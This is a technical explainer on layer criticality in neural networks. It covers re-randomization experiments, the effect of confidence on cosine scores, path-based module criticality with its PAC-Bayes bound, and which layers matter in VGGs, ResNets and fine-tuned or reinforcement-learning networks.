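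Averages over many layers or models are more trustworthy than the entry for one layer in one model, which is the least certain number in the data. The mean over all 54 layers of a model uses 162 draws, and the mean for one layer across fifty models uses 150, so a single odd draw hardly affects either. It would be unwise to base an argument on one surprising entry without more draws.

Re-initialization avoids this source of variation, but training from different starting weights might have produced a different network. To estimate the variation between training runs, Zhang and colleagues trained some of their fully connected networks five times each from different starting weights and reported the standard deviation.

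### Confident networks and hesitant ones

Cosine distance also depends on how confident the trained network was in the first place. Suppose that replacing a layer destroys all information about the image, and the network gives each of *K* categories the same probability, 1/*K*. The dot product with the original output *p* is then 1/*K*, the length of the new output is 1/√*K*, and the distance is

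$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

If the original network put all its probability on one of 1,000 categories, $\lVert p\rVert$ is 1 and the distance is about 0.97. If it gave its top category a probability of 0.1 and spread the rest evenly, $\lVert p\rVert$ is about 0.104 and the distance is about 0.70. In both cases the new output contains no information about the image, but the second network gets a lower score because its original output was closer to uniform.

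Re-randomizing a layer does seem to produce near-uniform outputs in some cases. When Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomized the fourth layer of their digit classifier, the loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the correct answers, rose by 2.30. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30.

The training method affects confidence, sometimes deliberately. Label smoothing, which many recent ImageNet recipes use, replaces the target "100% goldfish" with a softer one. With a smoothing strength *α*, the target is

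$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original target}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

so for *α* = 0.1 and 1,000 categories, the correct category gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. Another technique, mixup, blends two training images and their labels, so that the target might be 60% goldfish and 40% fire engine. *Co-Mixup* (2021) reports that ordinary networks are overconfident, whereas classifiers trained with mixup tend to be underconfident. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) finds overconfidence in PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, though less than in a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-100.

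The gap can be wide even when the architecture is the same. In a post on PyTorch's forum, *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50*, a user reported running one image through two versions of ResNet-50 that PyTorch distributes. The older version's confidence in its top category was 99.8%, and the newer version's was 58.4%. One image is weak evidence about the average, but Gavrikov and colleagues' fifty models include one trained with the newer recipe, so such differences probably affect their comparison.

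How much the original network's confidence affects the distance depends on the altered network's output. If that output is uniform, an original top probability of 0.998 gives a distance of 0.968, and one of 0.584, with the rest spread evenly, gives 0.946, so moderate differences in confidence hardly matter. They matter more when the altered network still favors some classes over others.

The three-image example can show this. Multiplying the final classifier's weights and offsets by a positive constant multiplies the numbers that enter the softmax by the same constant. This doesn't change the ranking of the categories, so it changes none of the network's answers, either before or after an earlier layer is replaced. The accuracy drop is 67 points whatever the constant, but the cosine score varies with the constant.

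| Multiplier | Original output | Distance, image 1 | Distance, image 2 | Distance, image 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.271 | 0.129 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.051 | 0.318 | 0.667 | 0.345 |
| 2 | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | 0.043 | 0.679 | 0.953 | 0.558 |
| Very large | Close to (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

A very large multiplier puts nearly all of each output's probability on one category, so the cosine score becomes the share of images whose answer changed. A very small multiplier makes all outputs nearly uniform, so the score goes to zero. The same layer in effectively the same classifier can therefore score 13% or 56%.

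The effect can also go the other way. For the first image, where the network's answer stays the same, doubling the inputs to the softmax slightly lowers the distance, because a confident network's top probability is harder to shift. So we can't assume that scores for models trained with softened labels are all too low and correct them upwards. If such a model has a lower average criticality than the baseline, its layers may matter less, or it may just be less confident.

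To tell these apart, a researcher could rescale each model's softmax inputs until its average confidence matches its accuracy, and then measure criticality. Or they could report the share of images whose top category changes, alongside the cosine score. This share needs no labels and the multiplier doesn't affect it, but it misses changes that leave the top category in place. If two training methods differ on both measures, confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

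### Where "critical" begins

Zhang and colleagues call a layer non-critical if replacing it causes a "negligible" loss of performance. They acknowledge in a footnote that no universal threshold for this exists across models and tasks, but they didn't think they needed one because critical and non-critical layers differed too sharply in their results to be confused.

Gavrikov and colleagues found that most layers fall between the two labels, which correspond to scores near 0% and near 100% on their scale. The difference from the earlier work could come from their replacing single layers instead of whole blocks, studying networks with batch normalization, or using a score that responds to changes too small to alter the network's answer.

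For one of their tests, Mason-Williams and colleagues counted a layer as good if the altered model stayed within 10% of its original accuracy. In their digit classifier, resetting the second layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, and resetting the sixth lowered it by 7.0. Both drops are within the 10% limit, and they call both layers robust in the main text. With a limit of 5 points, both layers would be critical. Elsewhere, they group the sixth layer with the first, where the drop was 40 points, as layers with a higher accuracy deviation.

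A fixed cut-off on the cosine score would also let the network's confidence change whether a layer counts as critical. With a cut-off of 0.5, the layer in the three-image example would be non-critical in one version of the network, where it scores 0.345, and critical in the other, where it scores 0.558, although both versions give exactly the same answers. It is safer to publish the scores and check whether any conclusion based on the number of critical layers holds with a different cut-off.

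## Criticality along the path from initial to trained weights

A full reset tests a layer only at its initial weights. Two layers that both fail there look equally critical, even if one keeps working until its weights are nearly back to their initial values and the other fails after a small step toward them. The first layer depends much less on its exact trained weights. Chatterji and colleagues move one module's weights back along a straight line from their trained values to their initial ones, so they need only those two sets of weights and no checkpoints from during training. They measure how far back the module can go and how much random noise it tolerates there, and combine the two into one number, the path-based module criticality.

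### Building the score

Let $\theta_d^0$ be the starting weights of module *d* and $\theta_d^T$ its trained weights. A point on the line between them is

$$\theta_d^{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_d^0+\alpha\,\theta_d^T$$

With *α* = 1 the module has its trained weights, with *α* = 0 it has its initial weights, and with *α* = 0.5 its weights are halfway between the two. All other modules keep their trained weights. When Chatterji and colleagues reduced *α* for single modules of a ResNet-18, the training error, training loss and test error all rose steadily.

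They then add noise. Each weight gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. If the training error stays low even for a large *σ*, many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, and the module sits in a wide valley. The score is

$$\mu_d=\min_{0\le\alpha,\,\sigma\le 1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\;:\;\text{mean training error at }\theta_d^{\alpha}+\text{noise}\;\le\;\varepsilon\right\}$$

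where $\lVert\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared changes in the module's weights, and *ε* is the highest training error allowed, 10% in the main experiments. The top of the fraction is the squared distance that still separates the module from its starting weights. A module that can go most of the way back, and tolerates a lot of noise there, gets a low score.

Two hypothetical modules each have a squared distance of 100 between their starting and trained weights. The first stays within the error limit at *α* = 0.2 with *σ* = 0.1, so its score is 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. The second can go back only to *α* = 0.9 and tolerates noise of only *σ* = 0.05, so its score is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400. The second score is 81 times the first, with a factor of about 20 from the remaining distance and a factor of 4 from the noise.

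A larger *α* can give a lower score than the smallest possible *α*. If the first module also tolerated *σ* = 0.3 at *α* = 0.5, its score would fall to 0.25 × 100 / 0.09, or about 278, because the extra noise would lower the score more than the greater distance would raise it.

Taken literally, the formula gives a criticality of zero to any module that can be fully reset, with a little noise added, without much loss in performance, because *α* can then be 0. The path therefore adds detail mainly about modules that can't be reset this way.

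The error limit also applies only at the chosen point, so the error can rise above the limit as *α* falls and then drop below it again. The module could then get a low score even though no continuous valley leads back towards its starting weights. This can't happen in a deep network that has no non-linear steps and has been trained to a minimum of the squared error. With the other layers fixed, the network's output is linear in one layer's weights, so the squared error along the line is a quadratic in *α* that curves upwards. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) use this in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* to prove that such networks have no barrier between two settings of a single layer.

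The proof doesn't cover ReLUs, which real networks have. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) identified several training mechanisms that produce networks whose loss doesn't fall steadily on the line from initial to final weights. But those experiments moved all the weights together, and the loss may fall more steadily when only one module's weights move.

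The size of the noise is hard to compare across modules. In ResNet-50's layer 3.5 conv2, the starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so noise with *σ* = 0.1 would be more than three times as large. The same *σ* also moves a module with more weights further, because the typical length of the noise vector is *σ* times the square root of the number of weights. At *σ* = 0.01, this length is about 7.7 for 3.5 conv2 and about 1 for the stem.

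Network criticality is the sum of the scores over all modules. It differs from average layer criticality, which is the mean re-randomization score over a network's layers and has its own relationship with accuracy.

### What the PAC-Bayes bound contributes

Chatterji and colleagues wanted a score that predicts generalization error, the test error minus the training error. They start from the extreme case in which training changes no weights. The network would then compute a function that doesn't depend on the training data, so its error would be very high but about the same on training and test images. The more a network depends on its weights having moved from their initial values, the more room it has had to fit peculiarities of the training images.

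PAC-Bayes theory turns this intuition into a bound. It uses two distributions over weights, a prior chosen before seeing the data and a posterior that may depend on the data. The bound limits how far the average test error of networks drawn from the posterior can exceed their average training error. It gets tighter with more training images and looser as the posterior moves away from the prior.

Here the prior is centred on the starting weights. The posterior is centred on the weights that have moved part of the way back, with noise of size *σ* around them. Write $c_d=\alpha_d^2\lVert\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0\rVert^2/\sigma_d^2$ for each module, $k_d$ for its number of weights and *m* for the number of training images. With probability 1 − *δ* over the choice of training images, and leaving out some smaller terms,

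$$\text{mean test error}\;\le\;\text{mean training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac14\sum_d k_d\ln\!\left(1+\frac{c_d}{k_d}\right)+\ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{m-1}}$$

Since $k\ln(1+c/k)$ is at most $c$, replacing each logarithmic term with $c_d$ gives a slightly looser bound that contains the sum of the $c_d$. This sum has the same form as network criticality, so the theory explains why the score divides squared distance by squared noise and sums over modules.

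However, both errors in the bound are for the perturbed networks, whose weights have been moved back toward their initial values and had noise added, not for the trained network. To apply the bound to the trained network, Chatterji and colleagues must also assume that its test error is no higher than the perturbed networks' average. They conjecture that this holds for almost any realistic data and any known gradient-based training method. The steady rise in test error in their ResNet-18 fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Their appendix has a second bound that covers the trained network itself, but it uses the product of the layers' weight norms, and they say such bounds are numerically much looser.

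The bound also differs from the score in that it perturbs all modules at once, whereas network criticality uses the best *α* and *σ* found for each module separately. A network that tolerates a change to any one module may not tolerate changes to all of them together.

The bound is also too loose to predict an error rate. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Chatterji and colleagues measured a network criticality of about 220,000 for ResNet-18. A quarter of 220,000 divided by 49,999 is about 1.1, and its square root is 1.05, so the bound would allow a test error above 100%. The case for network criticality therefore depends on whether it ranks real networks correctly.

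### Ranking nine architectures

As a first check, Chatterji and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on correct labels to one trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly changed. The network with changed labels had a higher error (35% versus 4.62%) and a higher network criticality. They trained it without the random flips and crops they otherwise used, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

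The main test, published in 2020, covered nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Seven are convolutional: four ResNets, two VGGs (plain networks without skip connections) and DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output to many later layers. The other two are fully connected, with two hidden layers each. Only the fully connected networks had batch normalization. Leaving it out of the convolutional networks avoids the problem of stale means and variances.

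| Network | Generalization error, CIFAR-10 | Network criticality, CIFAR-10 (thousands) | Generalization error, CIFAR-100 | Network criticality, CIFAR-100 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.61% | 220 | 30.6% | 1,600 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3% | 170 | 29.3% | 1,400 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4% | 630 | 25.5% | 1,300 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 180 | 31.1% | 1,900 |
| VGG-16 | 7.47% | 270 | 32.69% | 4,600 |
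| DenseNet-121 | 7.8% | 410 | 35.3% | 2,600 |
| VGG-11 | 8.51% | 280 | 43.5% | 240 |
| Fully connected, larger | 26.45% | 6,200 | 53.17% | 23,000 |
| Fully connected, smaller | 29.83% | 5,700 | 57.59% | 12,000 |

On both datasets, lower network criticality tended to go with better generalization. Chatterji and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's *τ*. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the two rankings put the same network first, and then

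$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The reported correlation for network criticality is 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best rival measure had 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100.

The competing measure that scored 0.42 is closely related to network criticality. It uses the same fraction but fixes *α* at 1, so it measures how much noise the trained weights tolerate without being moved back toward their initial values. Moving them back raised *τ* from 0.42 to 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.55 on CIFAR-100. In the published tables, these increases correspond to three more agreeing pairs out of 36 on CIFAR-10 and six more on CIFAR-100.

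Much of the agreement comes from the two fully connected networks, which generalize far worse than the others and have far higher criticality. Pairing each of them with each of the seven convolutional networks gives 14 pairs, and the two rankings agree on all 14 for both datasets. A new measure is hardly needed to predict this, because convolutional networks are already widely known to do better on photographs. Among the convolutional networks alone, the rankings agree on 14 pairs and disagree on 7 for each dataset, so *τ* falls to about 0.33. If the two rankings were unrelated, agreement at least this good would still occur about 19% of the time.

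The rival measures' scores drop even more when the fully connected networks are left out. None exceeds about 0.14 on CIFAR-10, and all are negative on CIFAR-100. Network criticality still scores best among the measures tested, but seven networks are too few to establish that it works.

Six of the seven disagreeing pairs on CIFAR-100 involve VGG-11, because it has the worst generalization of the convolutional networks yet by far the lowest criticality. Every other network's criticality at least doubled from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, while VGG-11's fell. This may be a failure of the measure or a problem with that one measurement. We can't tell which from the tables, because they have one value per network and no error ranges.

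Chatterji and colleagues found the opposite relationship between network criticality and generalization error when they trained four ResNet-18s that differed only in their number of channels. On CIFAR-10, generalization error fell from 6.27% for the narrowest to 2.88% for the widest, but network criticality rose from about 100,000 to 670,000. The two rankings were exactly opposite (*τ* = −1), so choosing the width with the lowest criticality would select the worst of the four networks. On CIFAR-100, *τ* was −0.66. The rival measures also had a *τ* of −1 on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that wider networks have more weights, so sums over weights tend to grow.

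In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, initialization, optimizer and architecture. They found that some layers are more sensitive than others to the choice of initialization, but that the shape of the loss along the line from initial to final weights doesn't indicate changes in test accuracy. This is another reason not to infer much from the path alone, although they didn't study Chatterji and colleagues' score, which also includes the width of the valley.

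*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) found that networks generalize better when training turns their layers' weights further from their initial direction, as measured by cosine distance. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that staying near the initial weights is good, because network criticality depends on how far a module's weights could be moved back after training without hurting performance. Weights may move a long way in training even when a smaller change would have been enough. The distance they move is also a poor guide to which individual modules are critical.

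### Pretrained networks

The starting weights need not be random. In transfer learning, engineers train a network on a large dataset and then continue training it (fine-tune it) on another task. Moving a module of the fine-tuned network back along its path returns it to its pretrained weights, so the test measures how much the module depends on fine-tuning. A non-critical module may still rely heavily on pretraining.

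*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) applied this analysis to ResNet-50s without batch normalization. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on chest X-rays or on one of three DomainNet collections: photographs, clip art and quick drawings. For comparison, other ResNet-50s were trained on the same tasks from random weights.

They revised the definition of module criticality in several ways:

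- The path can begin at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the final one. On the X-rays, training continued long enough for the networks to overfit, so the final weights weren't the best ones.
- The path can be direct, meaning the straight line used before, or it can be the optimization path, which follows the checkpoints saved during training.
- The noise is proportional to the size of the module's weights (their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares), which makes the noise easier to compare across modules.

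The path can end at either the best or the final checkpoint and can follow either of two routes, which gives four versions. Neyshabur and colleagues found all four informative, but preferred the best checkpoint as the end point. They argue that the link between criticality and generalization still holds because the proof doesn't depend on which end point is used. The criticality of the network is still the sum of the criticalities of its modules.

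In the fine-tuned networks, the valleys became tighter from the input towards the output, so by this measure higher layers are more critical. Neyshabur and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that lower layers detect general features useful for many tasks, while higher layers specialize. The pattern makes sense if fine-tuning has to change the specialized layers most. However, they judged the valleys from heat maps rather than by ranking numerical scores.

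A plain reset gave somewhat different results. On the X-rays, the first convolution was critical, even though lower layers generally had wider valleys. The pattern across modules resembled that of ordinary image classifiers, except that the final classifier became critical in the fine-tuned network. Neyshabur and colleagues expected this, since the classifier has to produce outputs for new categories, and pretraining can't supply weights for those as it does for the convolutions.

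Modules in the networks trained from random weights were more sensitive. Their valleys also changed shape at a transition point partway along the path. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the module may have moved into a different basin, but they leave this open. A basin is a region where the loss stays low along straight lines between good solutions.

Interpolating between whole networks gave clearer evidence of basins. Performance generally didn't drop along the line between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some points in between were slightly better than either end. It dropped clearly between two networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same ones. The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for the networks trained from random weights.

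### Paths between trained networks

Adilova and colleagues did the same kind of interpolation one layer at a time. They trained two ResNet-18s without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using the same starting weights but a different order of images. They then replaced one layer of the first network with the average of the two networks' versions of that layer. The barrier is the loss of the altered network minus the average loss of the two originals.

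Averaging all the layers produced a barrier of 2.3, about the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Averaging any single layer at the end of training produced a barrier of at most about 0.2. Averaging the first five convolutions together also gave a barrier of 0.2, and adding the next two raised it to 1.4, although each of these seven layers had a barrier of about zero on its own. The middle layers accounted for most of the increase, whether layers were added to the group starting from the input or from the output.

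This supports the earlier concern about adding up scores from separate modules. The sum over these seven layers would be close to zero and wouldn't reflect the effect of changing them together. The experiment averaged two sets of trained weights instead of moving trained weights towards their initial values, so it doesn't show how inaccurate network criticality itself is.

Adilova and colleagues also compared averaging with random noise. In the ResNet-18s, they replaced a layer completely with the other network's version, and separately moved the layer's original weights the same distance in a random direction. The random change didn't raise the loss, but the other network's weights did in some layers. These were the same layers that Zhang and colleagues had found critical in ResNet-18 by resetting.

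A module can therefore tolerate a lot of Gaussian noise and still be fragile in particular directions, so *σ* alone can overstate its robustness. But noise is sometimes the harsher test. In small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, noise in directions that training hadn't explored strongly affected every layer, while moving towards the other network noticeably affected only the first.

Adilova and colleagues then tried to use these results in federated learning, where several parties train copies of a network on their own data and combine the weights. They averaged only the sensitive layers, and then only the others, and found no significant difference in performance.

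The most recent work on layer-wise paths uses paths that don't have to be straight. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) connect networks trained from different random starting weights. They move a layer slightly towards its counterpart in the other network, rescale it to keep the variance of its weights constant, train for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and repeat. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this failed when they moved all layers at once but succeeded when they worked through the layers in order from input to output. With extra tuning, the training loss stayed below 0.006 along the whole path.

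This limits what a high module criticality score can mean, although it isn't a retest of the measure, which allows no training after the weights have moved. A module whose error rises quickly on the straight line isn't necessarily isolated, because a curved route with adjustments along the way may keep the loss low. Tian and colleagues also found that the test loss of their ResNet-18 rose along the path while its training loss stayed low. Path-based module criticality sets its limit on training error, so a module can stay within that limit while the network gets worse on new images.

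## Which layers are critical in different architectures and tasks

In networks without skip connections, the critical layers lie near the input. Zhang and colleagues first saw this in their MNIST network, where the first layer was the only one they could not reset to its starting weights without the network failing. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, more of the early layers were critical. ResNets have critical layers throughout, at fairly regular intervals. Unless stated otherwise, the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments used neither batch normalization nor weight decay.

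### Plain networks

A VGG still works when its upper layers are reset to their initial weights, but it fails when any of them is removed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted one layer at a time from a 15-layer VGG. They gave every layer 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together. Accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they deleted.

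The two results are compatible. When a layer is deleted, the next layer receives channels it was never trained on, whereas the starting weights produce mixtures that it adapted to during training, as in the MNIST network. A plain network may therefore need an upper layer even if that layer does not have to be trained.

In VGG-16, the weights in the non-critical upper layers had also changed less from their starting values, measured by the root-mean-square change per weight. Restoring weights that have barely changed should do little damage, so this is plausibly part of the explanation. However, Zhang and colleagues found no such link in the MNIST network, so it isn't a reliable rule. VGG-16's top layers had also changed a lot when measured by the largest change in any single weight, yet resetting them did little damage.

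### The first block of each stage

In ResNets, the first block of each stage tends to be critical, while most later blocks in the stage are not. Zhang and colleagues suggest viewing each stage as a small network whose sensitive layers are at the beginning, as in a VGG.

The first block of a stage is more sensitive to being reset than other blocks, probably because the reset also randomizes the convolution on its skip connection. Most blocks have no such convolution, so they still pass on an intact copy of their input when their weights are random. In stage 3 of ResNet-50, the skip convolution has 524,288 learned weights because it turns 512 channels on a 28-by-28 grid into 1,024 channels on a 14-by-14 grid.

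An experiment by Zhang and colleagues tests this explanation, although they ran it to find out whether random weights could make a network harder to fool with manipulated images. They built ResNets in which separate layers between the stages changed the resolution, so every residual block, including the first of each stage, had an identity skip connection (one that passes its input on unchanged). Each time they ran the network, they gave one randomly chosen block random weights.

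In a version with four stages of four blocks, average accuracy on unmanipulated CIFAR-10 images fell only from 90.08% to 89.64%. If random weights in just one of the sixteen blocks had reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, the average would have fallen by five points. So none of the first blocks can have been critical in that sense. The experiment didn't replace the separate layers that changed the resolution. Those layers have no path around them, so they probably contain the critical weights instead.

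ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, also changes resolution in separate layers between its stages. If the explanation is right, those layers should be critical and the first blocks of its later stages should not.

### What happens when a block is deleted

Randomizing a block's weights removes what it learned but also adds noise, which deleting the block avoids. Veit and colleagues deleted blocks in a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization. They removed *F*(*x*) from one block at a time and kept the skip connection. Removing most blocks didn't noticeably change the error, while removing those that changed the resolution had a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave comparable results.

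The first block of a stage is critical in the resetting experiment but only modestly important in the experiment by Veit and colleagues. They kept the trained convolution on the skip connection, so the next block still received channels it could use. This suggests that much of the damage from resetting a whole first block comes from resetting that one convolution. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks also differed in depth and normalization.

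Veit and colleagues explain the resilience of ResNets by counting paths. With two blocks, the output is

$$y_2=x+f_1(x)+f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big)$$

and a signal can go through both blocks, either one, or neither. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so *n* blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting a block removes half of them. A VGG has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

On this view, a ResNet resembles an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble gets worse gradually as it loses members, and so did the ResNet as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks. With ten blocks deleted, the error was still around 20%, although only 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths remained, or about a thousandth. (The paper gives roughly a millionth, which seems to be a mistake.) Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it created paths that the network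 had never used in training.

The paths that matter in training are also fairly short. More than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient, which determines the direction in which each weight changes, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. Veit and colleagues measured this by sampling single paths, and found that those longer than about 20 blocks contribute almost no gradient. They conclude that most of the gradient comes from paths 10 to 34 layers deep.

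The ensemble comparison is only an analogy, because these paths share blocks, whereas members of an ordinary ensemble compute their answers separately. The output also can't be split into 2ⁿ separate contributions. In the equation above, $f_2$ receives the sum $x+f_1(x)$, and its ReLUs make it nonlinear, so $f_2(x+f_1(x))$ generally doesn't equal $f_2(x)+f_2(f_1(x))$. Deleting the first block also changes what the second one computes, because the second then receives only $x$.

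In a competing account, the blocks gradually refine a description of the image. The skip connections carry the description forward, and each block makes a small correction to it. Removing one block makes the description slightly worse, but later blocks can still use it. This account fits He and colleagues' finding that layers in deeper ResNets respond more weakly. It also gives the first block of a stage a special role, since that block has to convert the description to a new format.

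Both accounts predict that one deletion does little harm and that several deletions do gradually more. The swap results don't rule out refinement, because small corrections could be useful in more than one order. The deletion study therefore doesn't show which account is correct.

### One convolution in ResNet-18, and checks on the pattern

The explanation for whole blocks doesn't fully account for what Chatterji and colleagues found when they reset single modules. The module that stood out in their ResNet-18 was the second convolution in the first block of stage 2. It is not on the block's skip connection, whose own convolution kept its trained weights during the reset.

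One possible reason is that the skip connection loses information here. A one-by-one convolution with a stride of two reads only one in four positions of its input grid, so information at the other positions has to go through the block's main branch, where the second convolution is the last step. But this is also true of stages 3 and 4, where no convolution stood out as much, so it can't be the whole explanation.

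The pattern doesn't seem specific to one training setup. Chatterji and colleagues found similar patterns whether they measured the effect of resetting a layer by training loss, training error or test error. They also found a similar pattern when they replaced stochastic gradient descent, their usual optimizer, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

The check with Fixup initialization tests whether noise alone explains why a network fails when a layer is reset. Fixup sets the last convolution of each residual branch to zero before training, so resetting that convolution removes the branch's output, apart from any constant offset, instead of filling it with noise. If the same convolution is critical under Fixup, the failure must come at least partly from losing what the branch contributed.

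Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements with batch normalization and weight decay, separately and together. This mattered because their main networks were far from the best available. The table gives test errors for four of these networks.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Weight decay only | Batch normalization only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 11.0% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
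| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 41.1% | 33.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.9% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 22.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the contrast between critical and non-critical layers was still pronounced for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-50 on both datasets. The main change was the unexpected damage from epoch-1 weights in some of the ResNet-50s. So the contrast doesn't depend on leaving out batch normalization or weight decay. However, they judged this from heat maps, where moderate changes in individual layers can be hard to see.

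### Wider and deeper networks

Wider networks have fewer critical layers, at least if they are fully connected. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of outputs per layer and averaged the damage from resetting each layer except the first. On MNIST, the damage shrank as the layers got wider. They think a narrow network needs all its layers to fit the task, while a wide one can rely on its first layer and use the others for little more than random mixing. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10.

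They didn't run this test on convolutional networks. Chatterji and colleagues found that network criticality rose with width in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. That may only reflect the larger number of weights in wider networks, so it doesn't contradict the result for fully connected networks.

Zhang and colleagues give averages for ResNets of different depths. The next table shows the test error before and after resetting one block to its starting weights. The averages leave out the first block of each stage, so they cover only blocks with identity skip connections.

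| Network | Blocks averaged | CIFAR-10: intact | CIFAR-10: one block reset | ImageNet: intact | ImageNet: one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet-101 | 29 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 32.78% | 33.84% |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 31.74% | 32.42% |

On ImageNet, the average damage per block falls from 3.8 points in ResNet-50 to about 0.7 in ResNet-152. The average shrinks by a factor of more than five while the number of blocks in it grows by a factor of less than four, so the total damage summed over those blocks is also smaller in the deeper network.

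Blocks also vary widely around these averages. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation across blocks is 5.36 points, more than the average damage of 3.8 points. A few blocks probably account for much of this damage, while resetting most of the others does little. "Non-critical apart from the first block of each stage" is therefore a fair description of the deepest ResNets but too simple for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

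### Harder tasks

The same table shows more damage on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at every depth. The difference is especially clear in small networks. In ResNet-18, many blocks that were non-critical on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet, including blocks with an identity skip connection. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a network uses only as much of its capacity as the task requires, so fewer layers are non-critical when the task is harder.

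This is plausible, but ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in more than difficulty:

- ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. At 100 epochs and 128 images per batch, a ResNet-18 gets about a million weight updates on ImageNet and about 39,000 on CIFAR-10. Its layers have far more opportunity to move away from their starting weights and to adapt to one another.
- With 1,000 categories instead of ten, there are more wrong answers close to the right one. The same disturbance inside the network could change more answers, and the score counts wrong answers.
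- The stem is different. On ImageNet it shrinks the image before the first stage, and on CIFAR-10 it doesn't.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes and similar numbers of training images, so comparing them avoids the first two problems. In fully connected networks of similar width, layers were less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. This is better evidence that the difficulty of the task itself matters, though only for fully connected networks, which people rarely use for photographs.

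*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* extends the test beyond classification to networks that control simulated robot arms, which must reach a target. The networks all have the same basic architecture of two convolutions, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries memory between time steps, and an output layer. The robot was either the Fetch or the Jaco, which is harder to control. The colours and textures of the scene were either fixed or changed at random, and the network received either camera images alone or camera images and the positions of the arm's joints.

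The results mostly support the idea that harder tasks need more trained layers. The Fetch networks worked even with the output layer at its starting weights. Networks trained with random colours and textures needed weights from later in training than networks trained with a fixed scene did. In the hardest condition, a Jaco with random visuals and no joint positions, every layer was necessary.

That last result is hard to interpret, because the network also performed worst. Even the best of the trained networks in this condition failed on about 20% of targets in the standard scene, whereas most of the others almost always succeeded. Its layers may all have been necessary because the task was hard, or because incomplete training left the network fragile.

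The recurrent layer is a partial counterexample. Nearly all the networks still worked when this layer was reset to its starting weights, even when the visuals varied. But networks trained on the harder task, with random visuals, relied more on memory. Holding the memory at a constant average value lowered their success rate by 16 to 33 percentage points, compared with at most 8 points for the other networks. The random starting weights were apparently good enough to provide this memory, so resetting a layer can miss this kind of dependence on it.

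Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, compared easy and hard tasks within one dataset by training small networks with a single hidden layer to tell two MNIST digits apart. The easy pair was 0 and 7, the least alike by a standard measure of image similarity, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. The researchers then changed the trained weights without retraining. When they replaced each weight with its sign (+1 or −1), accuracy on the hard pair fell to chance, while the network for the easy pair kept most of its accuracy. Random noise also did more damage to the network trained on the hard pair.

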